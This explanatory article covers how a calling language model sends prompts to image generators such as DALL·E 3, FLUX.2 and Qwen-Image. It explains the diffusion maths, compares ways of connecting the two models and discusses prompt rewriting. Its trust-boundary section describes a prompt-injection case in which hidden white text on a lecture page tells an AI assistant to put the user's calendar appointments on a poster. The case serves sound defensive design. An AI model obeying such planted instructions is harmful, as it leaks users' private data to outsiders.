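# Language models that delegate image generation: building and securing the link to a diffusion model

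## How a language model and an image generator work together

In delegated image generation, a language model responds to a user's request for a picture by writing a description, the prompt, and sending it to a second model, the image generator. The language model is called the calling model. The image generator turns the prompt into a picture, which appears in the conversation. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. A network called the text encoder turns the prompt into the numbers that guide those steps.

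Many of the engineering and security problems in combining a language model with an image generator arise at the link between them. The language model may have read a private calendar, a stranger's web page and an uploaded file before it writes the prompt, and the image generator works from whatever prompt it receives.

Microsoft researchers built an early version of this arrangement in March 2023, when Wu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Visual ChatGPT*, connected a text-only ChatGPT to 22 visual models, including the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. That October, OpenAI added a similar arrangement to ChatGPT, in which GPT-4 talked to the user and wrote the prompts for DALL·E 3, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI moved away from this arrangement in March 2025 with GPT-4o. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4o's image generation as an autoregressive model (one that produces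 its output piece by piece, each piece depending on the earlier ones) embedded in ChatGPT, and contrasted it with DALL·E, a diffusion model. ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, added a thinking mode that reasons and uses live web search before producing the final picture, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* reported that only paying subscribers got this mode. Images 2.5 followed on September 8, 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported that more than 3 billion pictures a week were passing through the company's image products. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a system card for Images 2.6. The Images 2.0 card does not disclose whether that generator is a diffusion model, so results from it are evidence about the link between components but not about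 diffusion specifically.

### The path of one request

OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* includes an example request for a picture of a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. Besides the two models, handling this request involves an application, which is the program the user sees, and a platform, which is the software that hosts the models and carries messages between them.

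1. The user types the sentence into the application.
2. The application sends the sentence to the calling model along with a list of tools that the model may use. In a real product it usually adds the conversation so far and the developer's standing instructions. In OpenAI's example the list has one entry, image generation, and that entry names the image generator to use.
3. The calling model outputs either ordinary text or a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. A developer can also force the tool call. At this point the calling model rewrites the user's sentence, and the result is the revised prompt.
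4. The platform passes the revised prompt to the image generator, with any input pictures and with settings such as size, quality and file format.
5. The image generator makes the picture. The platform wraps it in a record that holds an identifier, a status, the revised prompt and the picture itself in base64, an encoding that writes binary data as plain characters.
6. The application decodes the characters into an image file and displays it, with any text that the calling model has added.

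In the sample record, the user's wording leaves unclear which animal wears the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. The user won't learn of these changes from the conversation unless the application displays the revised prompt. xAI's *Image generation* documents nearly the same exchange for its Grok models, including the base64 field, so the pattern isn't limited to one company.

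Commercial systems put checks along this path. In Images 2.0, classifiers evaluate the request before it reaches the image generator, a second model inspects all text and pictures entering the generator, and the same model inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. Any of these checks can stop the process before the user receives a picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a safety system with the same basic design.

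A language model produces text and cannot start another program, so step 3 requires ordinary software to read that text and act on it. Visual ChatGPT is a useful example because every part of this process is visible. Its language model could not take images as input. For each visual tool, Wu and colleagues gave the model a name, a description of when to use the tool, and the format of the inputs and outputs. They also appended to every user message a fixed passage that ended with a question about whether a tool was needed. The surrounding program searched the model's reply for a tool name and arguments with regular expressions (patterns for matching text), ran the tool, and returned the result to the model as text.

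That system passed pictures between its parts as filenames. When a user uploaded a picture, the program gave it a unique name and added an invented exchange to the conversation history, in which the user announced the file and the assistant confirmed receipt. A generated picture got a longer name that recorded which operation had produced it and from which earlier file. The language model could therefore discuss, edit and deliver pictures, but it had access to their contents only through other tools that described them in words. Wu and colleagues noted that the model might fabricate filenames or image content, and they wrote instructions against this. Their worked cases show that an instruction can help, but not how often the model still fabricates.

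### How a diffusion model makes the picture

Training starts from finished pictures and ruins them. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, scaled every pixel value to lie between −1 and 1 and mixed the picture with random noise according to

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is noise from a standard normal distribution, and $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$. Each step has a small noise level $\beta_t$, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of the factors $1-\beta$ up to step $t$. It falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ rises, so the share of picture shrinks and the share of noise grows. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with $\beta$ rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the last step $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is about 0.00004, so the original picture has a weight of roughly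 0.006 and the result is practically all noise.

If a pixel has the value 0.6, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.64 and the noise drawn is −0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.18. Anyone who knew the noise could solve the equation for the original 0.6, so the network learns to predict the noise. During training, it receives $x_t$ and $t$ and outputs an estimate of the noise. The training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between that estimate and $\epsilon$, the noise that was added.

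The model of Ho and colleagues had no prompt and drew whatever its training pictures resembled. A text-to-image model receives one more input, $c$, the numerical representation of the prompt, so its prediction becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$. To make a new picture, the software fills a canvas with pure noise and applies the same update at every step from the last to the first:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

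Each step subtracts a small portion of the predicted noise and rescales the result. Every step except the last then adds a little fresh noise $z$, scaled by $\sigma_t$. Later samplers need fewer steps but use the same kind of loop.

Models feed $c$ into the network in different ways. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) splits the caption into tokens (words or fragments of words) and runs them through a text encoder of about 1.2 billion parameters, roughly a third of the model's 3.5 billion. The encoder's output then goes into every attention layer of the image network. Attention lets one part of a network draw on information held in another. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and a decoder then expands the result into pixels. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes Stable Diffusion's denoising network as taking exactly three inputs: the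 noisy latent, the step number and the encoded prompt.

A model trained this way tends to follow its prompt loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced, and which Nichol and colleagues adapted to free text. During part of the training they replaced 20% of the captions with an empty sequence, written $\varnothing$, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At generation time the software asks for both predictions and combines them:

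$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\bigr)$$

The difference in the brackets is the prompt's contribution, and the weight $w$ scales it. The pixel with the noisy value 0.18 can serve as an example again, this time in the middle of a generation run, where no true answer exists. In this example, the network predicts noise of −0.2 without the prompt and −0.4 with it.

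| Weight $w$ | Combined noise prediction | Implied clean pixel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.375 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.525 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 0.825 |

At weight 0 the prompt has no effect. At weight 1 the model uses its ordinary prediction for that prompt. At weight 3, which Nichol and colleagues used for some of their published samples, the pixel's value goes well beyond both the prompted and unprompted predictions. This extrapolation brings pictures closer to their prompts but also makes them more alike, a drawback that *Generative Models* (2026) attributes to the push away from the unguided prediction. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) reports that guidance greatly improved the quality of its text-to-image samples. Sources define the weight differently, so a value copied from one to another may need converting. Ho and Salimans, for example, define $w$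 so that their 2 equals the 3 in the table.

Guidance amplifies the whole prompt. Its formula has no term that separates the user's words from those the language model added, so an unwanted phrase gets the same multiplier as the subject of the picture.

### What reaches the image generator, and what does not

In a plain text-to-image diffusion model, the calling model's words affect the image only through $c$. The other inputs are noise and a step number, which contain no information about the request. By the time the text encoder runs, the user's sentence, the details the calling model added and any phrase taken from a web page have been merged into one string. The same string produces the same $c$ whether an employee, a language model or an attacker wrote it. A system that needs to know where each part of a prompt came from must record this before the encoder runs, because no later component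 can reconstruct it.

Such a model also cannot refuse in words. It outputs an array of pixel values, and its sampling loop runs to the end for any $c$ it receives. The image may contain legible text, but that text does not reflect a decision about the request. A message telling the user that the assistant cannot make an image therefore comes from the calling model or the software around it.

The DALL·E 3 system card lists several safeguards outside the generator: refusals by ChatGPT, classifiers on the user's messages, blocklists, prompt rewriting and classifiers on finished images. Testers used DALL·E 3 both through ChatGPT and through the API, the interface for other programs, and OpenAI warned that the two routes sometimes had different safeguards and so could give different results. OpenAI also changed the generator itself by filtering the most explicit pictures out of the training data.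 Filtering affects what a model is likely to draw but doesn't enable it to decline a request, and early versions of DALL·E 3 could still produce sexual content.

This argument has two limits. First, an editing model can also take images as input. Nichol and colleagues gave theirs extra input channels for the surrounding picture and for a mask that marks the region to fill, so a photograph can shape the output without passing through the text encoder. Second, the argument covers only plain diffusion models. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to transform adversarial requests into safe ones, which a denoising loop alone cannot do. A reviewer who does not know what sits behind an image tool should not assume that it cannot act on instructions.

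### The poster example and its trust boundaries

An employee asks an AI office assistant to make a poster for Thursday's lecture. She gives it the address of a web page that announces the lecture and uploads a photograph of the speaker. The assistant also has access to her calendar, which lists the lecture's room and starting time along with everything else she is doing that week. The calling model reads the page, the photograph and the calendar, writes a prompt, and sends it with the photograph to an image generator that another company runs.

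A trust boundary is a point where data passes between components that have different permissions or deserve trust for different reasons. The poster crosses seven of them.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Why trust changes there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User to calling model | The request for a poster | The employee may give instructions, within her own permissions |
| Web page to calling model | Title, speaker and abstract, plus anything else on the page | Whoever edits the page has no authority over the assistant |
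| Photograph to calling model | The image, any writing in it, and data stored in the file | The employee chose the file but may not have made or inspected it |
| Calendar to calling model | Room and time, plus any other entries the search returns | The entries are private, and outsiders may have written some of them through invitations |
| Calling model to image generator | The revised prompt, the photograph and the settings | The data leaves the office, and the prompt now mixes material from every source above |
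| Image generator to application | The picture and the record that comes with it | Nobody has checked the picture, and a model that reads it later may act on writing inside it |
| Application to the employee and her audience | The finished poster | Readers will take it for the office's own statement |

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows an instruction in text or image content that the developer meant it to process as data. Suppose the lecture page contains a hidden instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI assistant to list the reader's appointments on the poster. A calling model that reads the page's text receives this instruction in the same stream of tokens as the lecture title. If the model complies, an outsider has steered a system with access to the calendar. The danger lies mostly with the calling model because it holds the private data and can issue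 tool calls. The same instruction in a plain diffusion model's prompt would only change the picture.

Least privilege limits what such an attack can reach by giving each component only the data and permissions its task needs. The poster needs one calendar entry, so the assistant should not fetch the whole week. The image generator needs a description and a photograph, but not a calendar password.

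Security here has three separate aims, and a system can meet two of them while failing the third. Confidentiality means that private information reaches only those who need it. If the calling model includes Thursday's medical appointment in the prompt as background, it breaks confidentiality even if the poster looks perfect, because the text is now on another company's servers. Integrity means that the result and the assistant's actions follow the employee's request and the facts of the lecture. A planted instruction that swaps the registration address breaks integrity even if it exposes no secret and produces no offensive picture.

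Preventing harmful output concerns the picture itself, regardless of who asked for it. The employee could request a degrading image of the speaker, and every component would be following its user's instructions, with no leak or injection. An image can also be harmful without anyone intending it. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally drew public figures whom nobody had requested by name. Neither access controls on the calendar nor a check for names in the prompt would have prevented this.

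The table applies when only the calling model reads the web. A generator with its own search, as in the thinking mode of Images 2.0, adds an eighth boundary, where a stranger's text can enter after the calling model has finished. Cleaning the lecture page before the calling model reads it does not protect against text that enters there.

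## Choosing how to connect the two models

An engineer who connects a language model to an image generator must decide what form requests to the generator take. A request can be a written prompt, a structured plan that lists objects and their positions, or a set of numbers from inside the language model. The engineer can also use one model for both jobs. The choice affects how closely the picture can follow the request and determines what people can read, logs can record and filters can check along the way.

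### A text prompt in a tool call

The otter picture used this connection. Until the text encoder runs, everything in the request except the settings and any attached pictures is ordinary text. A person can read it, the platform can log it, and a filter can search it for a name and delete the sentence containing that name.

A developer can also replace either model, because the two only need to share a written language. The code repository for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2*, an image generator with downloadable weights, recommends expanding prompts before generation. A user can do this with the Mistral language model that also serves as the text encoder, or with any model on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many language models. Switching between them requires no retraining.

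A sentence specifies geometry poorly. *LLM-grounded Diffusion* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested Stable Diffusion on 400 program-generated prompts. Each asked for the absence of an object, an exact number of objects, particular attributes on particular objects, or a given spatial relation between objects. Version 1.5 satisfied 37% of the prompts and version 2.1 satisfied 38%. Adding a language model did not solve the problem when it could only send the diffusion model a different sentence. In side-by-side samples, Visual ChatGPT failed on three of the four kinds of prompt.

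Those generators date from 2022. Black Forest Labs claims substantially better prompt adherence in its launch post for a newer one, *FLUX.2* (2025), so the gap is probably smaller in current products, though a company's announcement is weak evidence of how much smaller.

### A structured plan

Lian and colleagues had the language model write a plan instead. For a watercolor of a wooden table in a living room with an apple on it, one of their examples contains this plan:

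- a wooden table, at [65, 243, 344, 206]
- an apple, at [206, 306, 81, 69]
- a background caption, "A watercolor painting of a living room"
- a negative prompt, which lists what the picture should not contain and is empty here

The four numbers give the left edge, top edge, width and height of a box on a 512 by 512 pixel canvas. The table therefore runs from 65 to 409 across and 243 to 449 down, and the apple runs from 206 to 287 across and 306 to 375 down. The apple's box lies inside the table's box, which a program can confirm with four comparisons before the image is generated.

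Language models produce such plans reliably if they have an example to copy. With one worked example, GPT-3.5's layouts were correct for 89.8% of the prompts and GPT-4's for 100%. GPT-3.5 reached 99.0% with seven examples. With no example, the output format changed from run to run and was hard for a program to parse.

Stable Diffusion has no input for boxes, so Lian and colleagues built a controller that intervenes in the denoising loop.

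1. For each box, the software generates a picture of that object alone against the planned background.
2. Before each denoising step, it adjusts the latent (the compressed picture) so that the object forms inside its box.
3. It cuts the object out of the latent with a mask.
4. It then starts the full picture and pastes the cut-out objects into place during the early steps only. Diffusion models tend to settle where things go early and fill in detail later, so the remaining steps can blend the scene.

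The adjustment in step 2 lowers a score computed from the model's attention:

$$E = -\,\mathrm{Topk}_u\bigl(A_{uv}\,b_u\bigr) + \omega\,\mathrm{Topk}_u\bigl(A_{uv}\,(1-b_u)\bigr)$$

Here $A_{uv}$ is the attention from image location $u$ to word $v$ of the object's caption, and $b_u$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. Topk averages the largest values, and $\omega$ is 4. If attention to "apple" averages 0.5 inside the box and 0.2 outside, the score is −0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 0.3. If the averages change to 0.7 inside and 0.05 outside, the score falls to −0.5.

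This method raised accuracy on the 400 prompts from 37% to 77%. The plans were right 99% of the time, so most of the remaining errors arose in the drawing. This was clearest in counting, where 97% of plans were correct but only 62% of pictures were. An object detector did the scoring, so some of the apparent errors may be the detector's own. The method also did better in a small human comparison, which used a version with extra trained layers for reading boxes. Eleven people judged ten pairs of pictures and preferred this version for matching the prompt in 88% of responses, against 11% for plain Stable Diffusion.

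A readable plan also makes errors easier to find and fix. In one case, the language model laid out a table as if seen from above, but the diffusion model drew it from the side, so the apples ended up off the table. The mismatch was visible in the layout, and a follow-up request for a side view and corrected sizes produced a new plan and a correct picture.

This control has practical drawbacks. The controller reads attention and alters latents, so the developer must run the generator with access to its internals, which a hosted service that accepts only prompts and pictures does not provide. Every box also adds a generation run. A plan can still leak private information, since a caption can mention a medical appointment as easily as a prompt can. But the plan's separate fields make filtering easier, because a program can reject a caption of more than a few words or a box that nobody asked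 for.

### Internal representations

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates it in every layer. An image generator can use these hidden states as its encoded prompt, so a full language model replaces a smaller text encoder. This is meant to let the generator draw on the language model's knowledge as well.

The Qwen team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes one such design. The system places the user's prompt after a fixed instruction to describe the image's colors, quantities, shapes and spatial relationships. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model (one that reads pictures as well as text), processes the combined text in a single pass without generating any text. The system then feeds the hidden states from Qwen2.5-VL's last layer to a diffusion model with 20 billion parameters. Each token's hidden state contains 3,584 numbers,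 so a prompt of 100 tokens becomes a block of 358,400 numbers.

To edit an uploaded photograph, Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL to extract its meaning and a separate image encoder to preserve its visual detail. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model that uses Qwen3-VL and replaces the picture's hidden states with the image encoder's output. The text's hidden states can still contain information about the picture, because Qwen3-VL processes both. FLUX.2, from Black Forest Labs, couples a 24-billion-parameter Mistral vision-language model to its image network and accepts up to ten reference pictures. *Analysis-by-Proxy* (Baron, Dorfman and colleagues, 2026) reports that FLUX.2 joins the hidden states from layers 10, 20 and 30, and that the language model never receives the reference pictures.

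In all of these designs, the chatbot can send a prompt in plain words rather than vectors, and a model inside the image generator, such as Qwen2.5-VL or Mistral, can encode it. Qwen-Image-2.0 also includes a separate language model that expands the user's request into a longer written prompt before encoding. The prompt stays readable until it is encoded, and a reviewer should ask where the last readable version exists.

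Pan, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer between Modalities with MetaQueries*, removed the written prompt. They added trainable vectors, called queries, to the end of the language model's input. The system reads the language model's output at those positions, and a smaller network, the connector, converts it to the diffusion model's input format. They trained the queries, the connector and the diffusion model on 25 million captioned pictures and left the language model unchanged. The finished systems used 256 queries.

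This system drew the United States flag when asked for the flag of the country where Yellowstone National Park is located. Pan and colleagues compared it with an otherwise similar system that used last-layer hidden states, as Qwen-Image does. Both scored 0.78 on GenEval, an automatic test of whether images show the requested objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. On WISE, which tests world knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, the system with the queries scored 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the other.

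That comparison omits an obvious alternative, in which the calling model answers the Yellowstone question in words and sends "the United States flag" as the prompt. The same study provides some evidence that this may work well. On a test of visual common sense without negative prompts, DALL·E 3 with rewritten prompts scored 40.17, while the query system scored 28.83 and its base generator 25.17. DALL·E 3 is a different generator, so these scores do not isolate the effect of rewriting, but they give no reason to give up a readable prompt in order to use the calling model's knowledge.

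Vectors can also lose information that the language model had. Baron and colleagues collected 200 crowded scenes with instructions such as repainting the third scooter from the left. When they asked Qwen2.5-VL to write the target's bounding box, it was correct 89.0% of the time. When the same model's last-layer hidden states guided Qwen-Image-Edit, the edit changed the right object and nothing else only 57.5% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the diffusion model, since repainting an object cleanly is harder than locating it. To examine the vectors alone, the researchers trained small networks to predict the box from each layer's hidden states. The networks learned much faster from middle layers than from the last one, and the most useful layer varied with the request.

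The remedy was to draw the predicted box on the source picture and train the diffusion model to follow the box and then erase it. This scored highest of the methods compared. The next best method had the language model write a full description of the scene and then encoded that text. Both methods replaced an implicit signal with an explicit one, a box or a description. However, the experiment covers only one editing system.

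The benefit of a stronger encoder depends on how it is connected to the image network. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) compares a text-only encoder, umT5, with Qwen3-VL-8B in four models trained from scratch on the same data. Qwen3-VL scored lower on GenEval (65.52 against 67.30) when the image network accessed the prompt's vectors through a separate attention step, but slightly higher (68.50 against 67.93) when the vectors joined the image data in one sequence.

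The security drawback of vectors is that nobody can read them. A platform can store the 358,400 numbers, but a person looking at them cannot tell whether they describe a lecture or a medical appointment. As the box experiment shows, a trained network can recover specific facts from vectors, but only the kinds it was trained to detect, and only for the encoder it was trained on. Vectors can also carry far more information than a sentence. After further training, the query system of Pan and colleagues could reconstruct an input picture from its vectors, and more queries gave better reconstructions. Vectors could therefore contain a speaker's face, which a filter that searches text for her name would not detect.

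These vectors can also be sent over a network. The repository for Black Forest Labs' model includes an example in which a program on the user's computer sends a prompt to a remote text encoder, receives vectors and passes them to the generator. The generator has no text encoder and never receives the words. A company offering such a generator as a service would need to check the prompt before it is encoded, or accept vectors that its text filters cannot check.

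### One model for both jobs

In March 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* contrasted GPT-4o's built-in, autoregressive image generation with the diffusion-based DALL·E. An autoregressive image model generally predicts a sequence of image tokens, codes that each stand for a small piece of a picture, and a decoder turns the sequence into pixels. The addendum does not give GPT-4o's exact steps. Pan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o might resemble their own system, in which a language model's output guides a diffusion decoder, so "autoregressive" may not describe every stage of GPT-4o's image generation.

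Such a model can draw on its knowledge and on uploaded pictures without first summarizing them in a prompt. GPT-4o scored 0.89 on WISE, though it was tested on only 200 of the 1,000 prompts, while the best query system scored 0.55. Combining the two jobs in one model does not guarantee a high score, however. Janus-Pro-7B, which also generates image tokens autoregressively, scored 0.35, while FLUX.1-dev, a separate image generator, scored 0.50.

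Using a single model still leaves a boundary to secure, as OpenAI's description of GPT-4o shows. The chat model can refuse to start image generation. If it does make the call, classifiers can still block the prompt, and further checks can block the finished picture. OpenAI also kept these checks separate in Images 2.5.

In the poster example, using a single model would leave six of the seven trust boundaries in place. The request, web page, photograph and calendar entries would still come from different sources, and the picture would still pass to the application and then to the people who view it. Only the boundary between the calling model and the image generator would move inside the model. This could make confidentiality harder to protect, because a combined model may have the whole conversation, including the calendar, available while it draws, whereas a separate generator receives only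 what the calling model sends. A filter also has no prompt to clean unless the developer keeps one. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, developers receive a revised prompt, so a product can keep a readable request even when its maker describes image generation as native.

### What developers disclose about current generators

A product's name is a poor guide to how its models are connected. OpenAI names two models behind Images 2.5, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, and describes their training data and safety checks, but its system card does not say whether either uses diffusion. The card reports that OpenAI had the models draw a reasoning scratchpad and a final answer inside a picture, then graded the answer. Their pictures can therefore contain answers that a log of text output would miss, but the test does not show which architecture the models use.

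The Qwen team discloses much more, identifying the encoder, the diffusion model and the prompt-writing model in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*. Black Forest Labs describes FLUX.2 as a rectified flow model. Rectified flow is closely related to diffusion and also turns noise into a picture in steps, but it learns a direction of travel between the noise and the picture.

An image generator can be "one model" and still be separate from the chatbot that uses it. FLUX 3, which Black Forest Labs launched in July 2026, appears to be an example. According to VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX 3*, the company trained a single model on images, video and audio together instead of placing separate models behind a common interface. *FLUX 3 Model Overview*, an unofficial summary on Hugging Face, describes it as a diffusion transformer guided by text. If that summary is right, a chatbot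 that uses FLUX 3 still has to send it a prompt.

### The choice for the lecture poster

| Connection | What passes | What people and filters can inspect | What a developer can replace | Main gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text prompt | A written description, plus any pictures | The full wording | Either model, without retraining | Easy to read, log and edit |
| Structured plan | Captions, boxes and a background description | Every field, with automatic checks on positions | The planner easily; the generator only if the developer can control its internals | Control over number and placement |
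| Internal representations | Blocks of numbers, sometimes with picture data | Any text before encoding; afterwards only what a trained detector can recover | Usually requires retraining the link | Access to the language model's knowledge, with mixed results |
| One model | Internal data that the developer may not disclose | Inputs, the finished picture and a revised prompt if the product provides one | The whole model | Direct use of context and uploaded pictures |

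The office assistant should use a text prompt in a tool call. The assistant has read a private calendar, and the image generator belongs to another company, so the office needs to inspect each request before sending it. Vectors taken from the whole conversation could carry calendar details that no filter would recognize. The full plan-based method is unavailable because the office has no access to the internals of a hosted generator, and precise counting matters little for a poster with one speaker.

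The assistant can still use part of the planning method. The application can reserve one box for the photograph and another for the title, time and room, then add the text itself once the picture arrives, so the generator doesn't need the time or room. The photograph remains a separate problem, because reading the prompt doesn't show someone what is in an attached file. If the office ran its own generator and needed exact arrangements of many objects, the structured plan would be the better choice.

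## Turning a user's request into an image prompt

The request "make a poster for Thursday's lecture" doesn't specify the poster's colors, composition or style. In products such as ChatGPT and Grok, the calling model adds these details through prompt rewriting, which can improve the picture but can also replace what the user asked for.

### Why systems rewrite short requests

OpenAI had a technical reason to rewrite requests for DALL·E 3. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues started from the poor quality of image captions on the web. These captions usually name the main subject and omit the background, the number and position of objects, and any writing in the picture. Some don't describe the picture at all. The caption for one photograph of a bathtub only advertised a plumbing retailer.

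The researchers therefore built a captioner, a model that looks at a picture and writes a description, and trained it further on long, detailed examples. For the bathtub, it described the wooden wall, three hanging lamps, a window and a potted plant. They ran it on every picture in the training set and tested different mixtures of original and generated captions. The mixture with 65% generated captions did much worse than the others. The best mixture had 95% generated captions and 5% original ones, and DALL·E 3 was trained on it.

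Image generators do poorly on prompts that differ from their training captions. DALL·E 3 had learned mostly from long descriptions, but people tend to type short requests, so Betker and colleagues had GPT-4 lengthen them, a step they called upsampling. They measured its effect on Drawbench, a set of prompts that test for common failures in following instructions.

| Image generator | Correct with short prompts | Correct with upsampled prompts | Gain in points |
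| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DALL·E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% | 10.6 |
| DALL·E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% | 3.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% | 4.2 |

DALL·E 3 gained the most, as the training explanation predicts, although it also differs from the other two generators in many other ways. Upsampling also clarified unclear requests. For example, one Drawbench prompt is so misspelled that it is hard to read, and GPT-4 rewrote it as a clear description of a small boat with oars, sails or an engine.

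However, the test did not measure whether users would have wanted the details that upsampling added. A version of GPT-4 that can read images judged each picture against the original short prompt, and the researchers told it to ignore any objects that the prompt did not mention. A picture of a bird scaring a scarecrow therefore counted as correct no matter what else GPT-4 had added to the field. The scores show only that upsampling helped the requested content appear.

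Extra words also cannot give the generator an ability it lacks. Betker and colleagues found DALL·E 3 unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" and traced this to the captioner, which did not reliably state where objects were.

### What goes into the rewriter and what comes out

A rewriter needs the user's request, a set of standing instructions and usually the earlier conversation. Betker and colleagues published the instructions they gave GPT-4, which were to make short prompts extremely detailed, to write one description of 15 to 80 words per request, and to rework the whole description when the user asked for a change.

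In one worked example, "a man holding a sword" becomes a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, holding up a blade that glows blue. When the user then asks for red light, the new description keeps the figure and the forest but changes the glow. The second request makes no sense without the first, so the rewriter needs the conversation as well as the latest message.

Another example adds an elderly raccoon as the opponent of a frog playing dominoes. This teaches the model that it may invent a character, but no published rule requires it to keep the user's own details unchanged. An engineer who copies these instructions should add such a rule.

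Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* gives an example of output from the language model that rewrote every DALL·E 3 request on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. A developer sends the six-word prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". The response contains filter results and an 86-word version of the prompt, in a field named `revised_prompt`.

| Content of the revised prompt | Origin | What it settles |
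| --- | --- | --- |
| A watercolor of the Seattle skyline | The request | Medium and subject |
| A setting sun and warm hues | The rewriter | Time of day, weather and color |
| The Space Needle standing prominently | The rewriter | The focal point |
| Parks, Puget Sound and snow-covered Mount Rainier | The rewriter | The surroundings, and to some extent the viewpoint |
| Phrases about depth and dynamism | The rewriter | Very little that anyone could check in the picture |

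This rewrite preserves everything the developer stated, but it also decides several details the developer left open, and the result would not suit someone who wanted a gray, rainy Seattle. Repeating the request might not reveal the cause of an unwanted result, because Microsoft warned that the rewriting varies from run to run. A second attempt could change both the prompt and the starting noise.

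Developers on Azure could read the revised prompt but could not turn the rewriting off or customize it. Azure also rewrote prompts as a safety measure. According to Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?*, the service filtered the prompt after the rewrite and before generation.

### Where developers can still read the revised prompt

Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on Azure on March 4, 2026, and OpenAI retired it from its own service on May 12. Some interfaces still include the `revised_prompt` field, so an engineer has to check each one for it.

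| Interface | Does the developer receive the rewritten text? |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's image tool, which a calling model invokes | Yes, in `revised_prompt` |
| OpenAI's direct image interface | Not with GPT Image models |
| xAI's image tool, which Grok invokes | Yes, in a field named `prompt` |
| Google's Imagen rewriter, now superseded | Only when the original prompt had fewer than 30 words |

OpenAI's image tool, which handled the otter request, includes the `revised_prompt` field in its result. The reference for the direct interface, OpenAI's *Images*, still lists the field but notes that GPT Image models do not return it. These models may revise the prompt anyway, but a developer who calls them directly has no revised text to inspect and should at least save the prompt that the application sent.

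xAI's *Image Generation Tool* describes its `prompt` field as an aid to understanding and debugging. In its sample, a user asks for a surfing corgi in the style of a Japanese woodblock print, and Grok sends "A corgi surfing a big wave, Japanese woodblock print style". This prompt adds nothing and is slightly shorter than the request, so a calling model can write the prompt without embellishing it. xAI directs developers who already have an exact prompt to its direct interface.

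Google's rewriter for its Imagen models was on by default, but developers could switch it off. Google's *Use prompt rewriter* gives a sample response in which one request for two pictures of a formally dressed raccoon produced two different rewritten prompts, each attached to its own picture. This let a developer see which differences came from the text. The 30-word limit was a poor choice for anyone checking fidelity, because long requests are most likely to contain constraints that a rewrite could break.

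Google announced in *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* that all Imagen models would shut down as early as August 17, 2026. The replacements generate images inside Gemini, according to Google's *Nano Banana image generation*. Developers who migrate should check what text the new model returns rather than assume the response still includes the old `prompt` field.

### Three jobs in one rewrite

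In ChatGPT, OpenAI used the rewriting step to add visual detail to vague requests and to enforce policy, for instance by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms. The step also varied how people looked when the user had not specified their appearance.

OpenAI had evidence that the third job was needed. In an early trial, pictures of people tended to show subjects who were white, young and female. Sending the prompt unchanged would not have been neutral, because the generator uses patterns from its training to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. For example, a request for a portrait of a veterinarian may not describe the person's face, but the generator still has to produce one.

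But the three jobs are judged differently. Added detail succeeds if the user likes the picture, and policy enforcement succeeds if the picture follows the rules. Variation can only be judged across many pictures, such as a set of veterinarians. A rewriter that has to do all three jobs will sometimes do one worse in order to do another better.

To enforce policy, the rewriter replaced the names of famous people with descriptions. It changed a request for LeBron James as a jockey into one for a professional basketball player as a jockey, and it turned Nelson Mandela into a respected elderly Black politician in a Black Panther suit. The early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew the famous person anyway. A more precise description stays closer to the user's idea, but it also gives the generator more clues to the person's identity.

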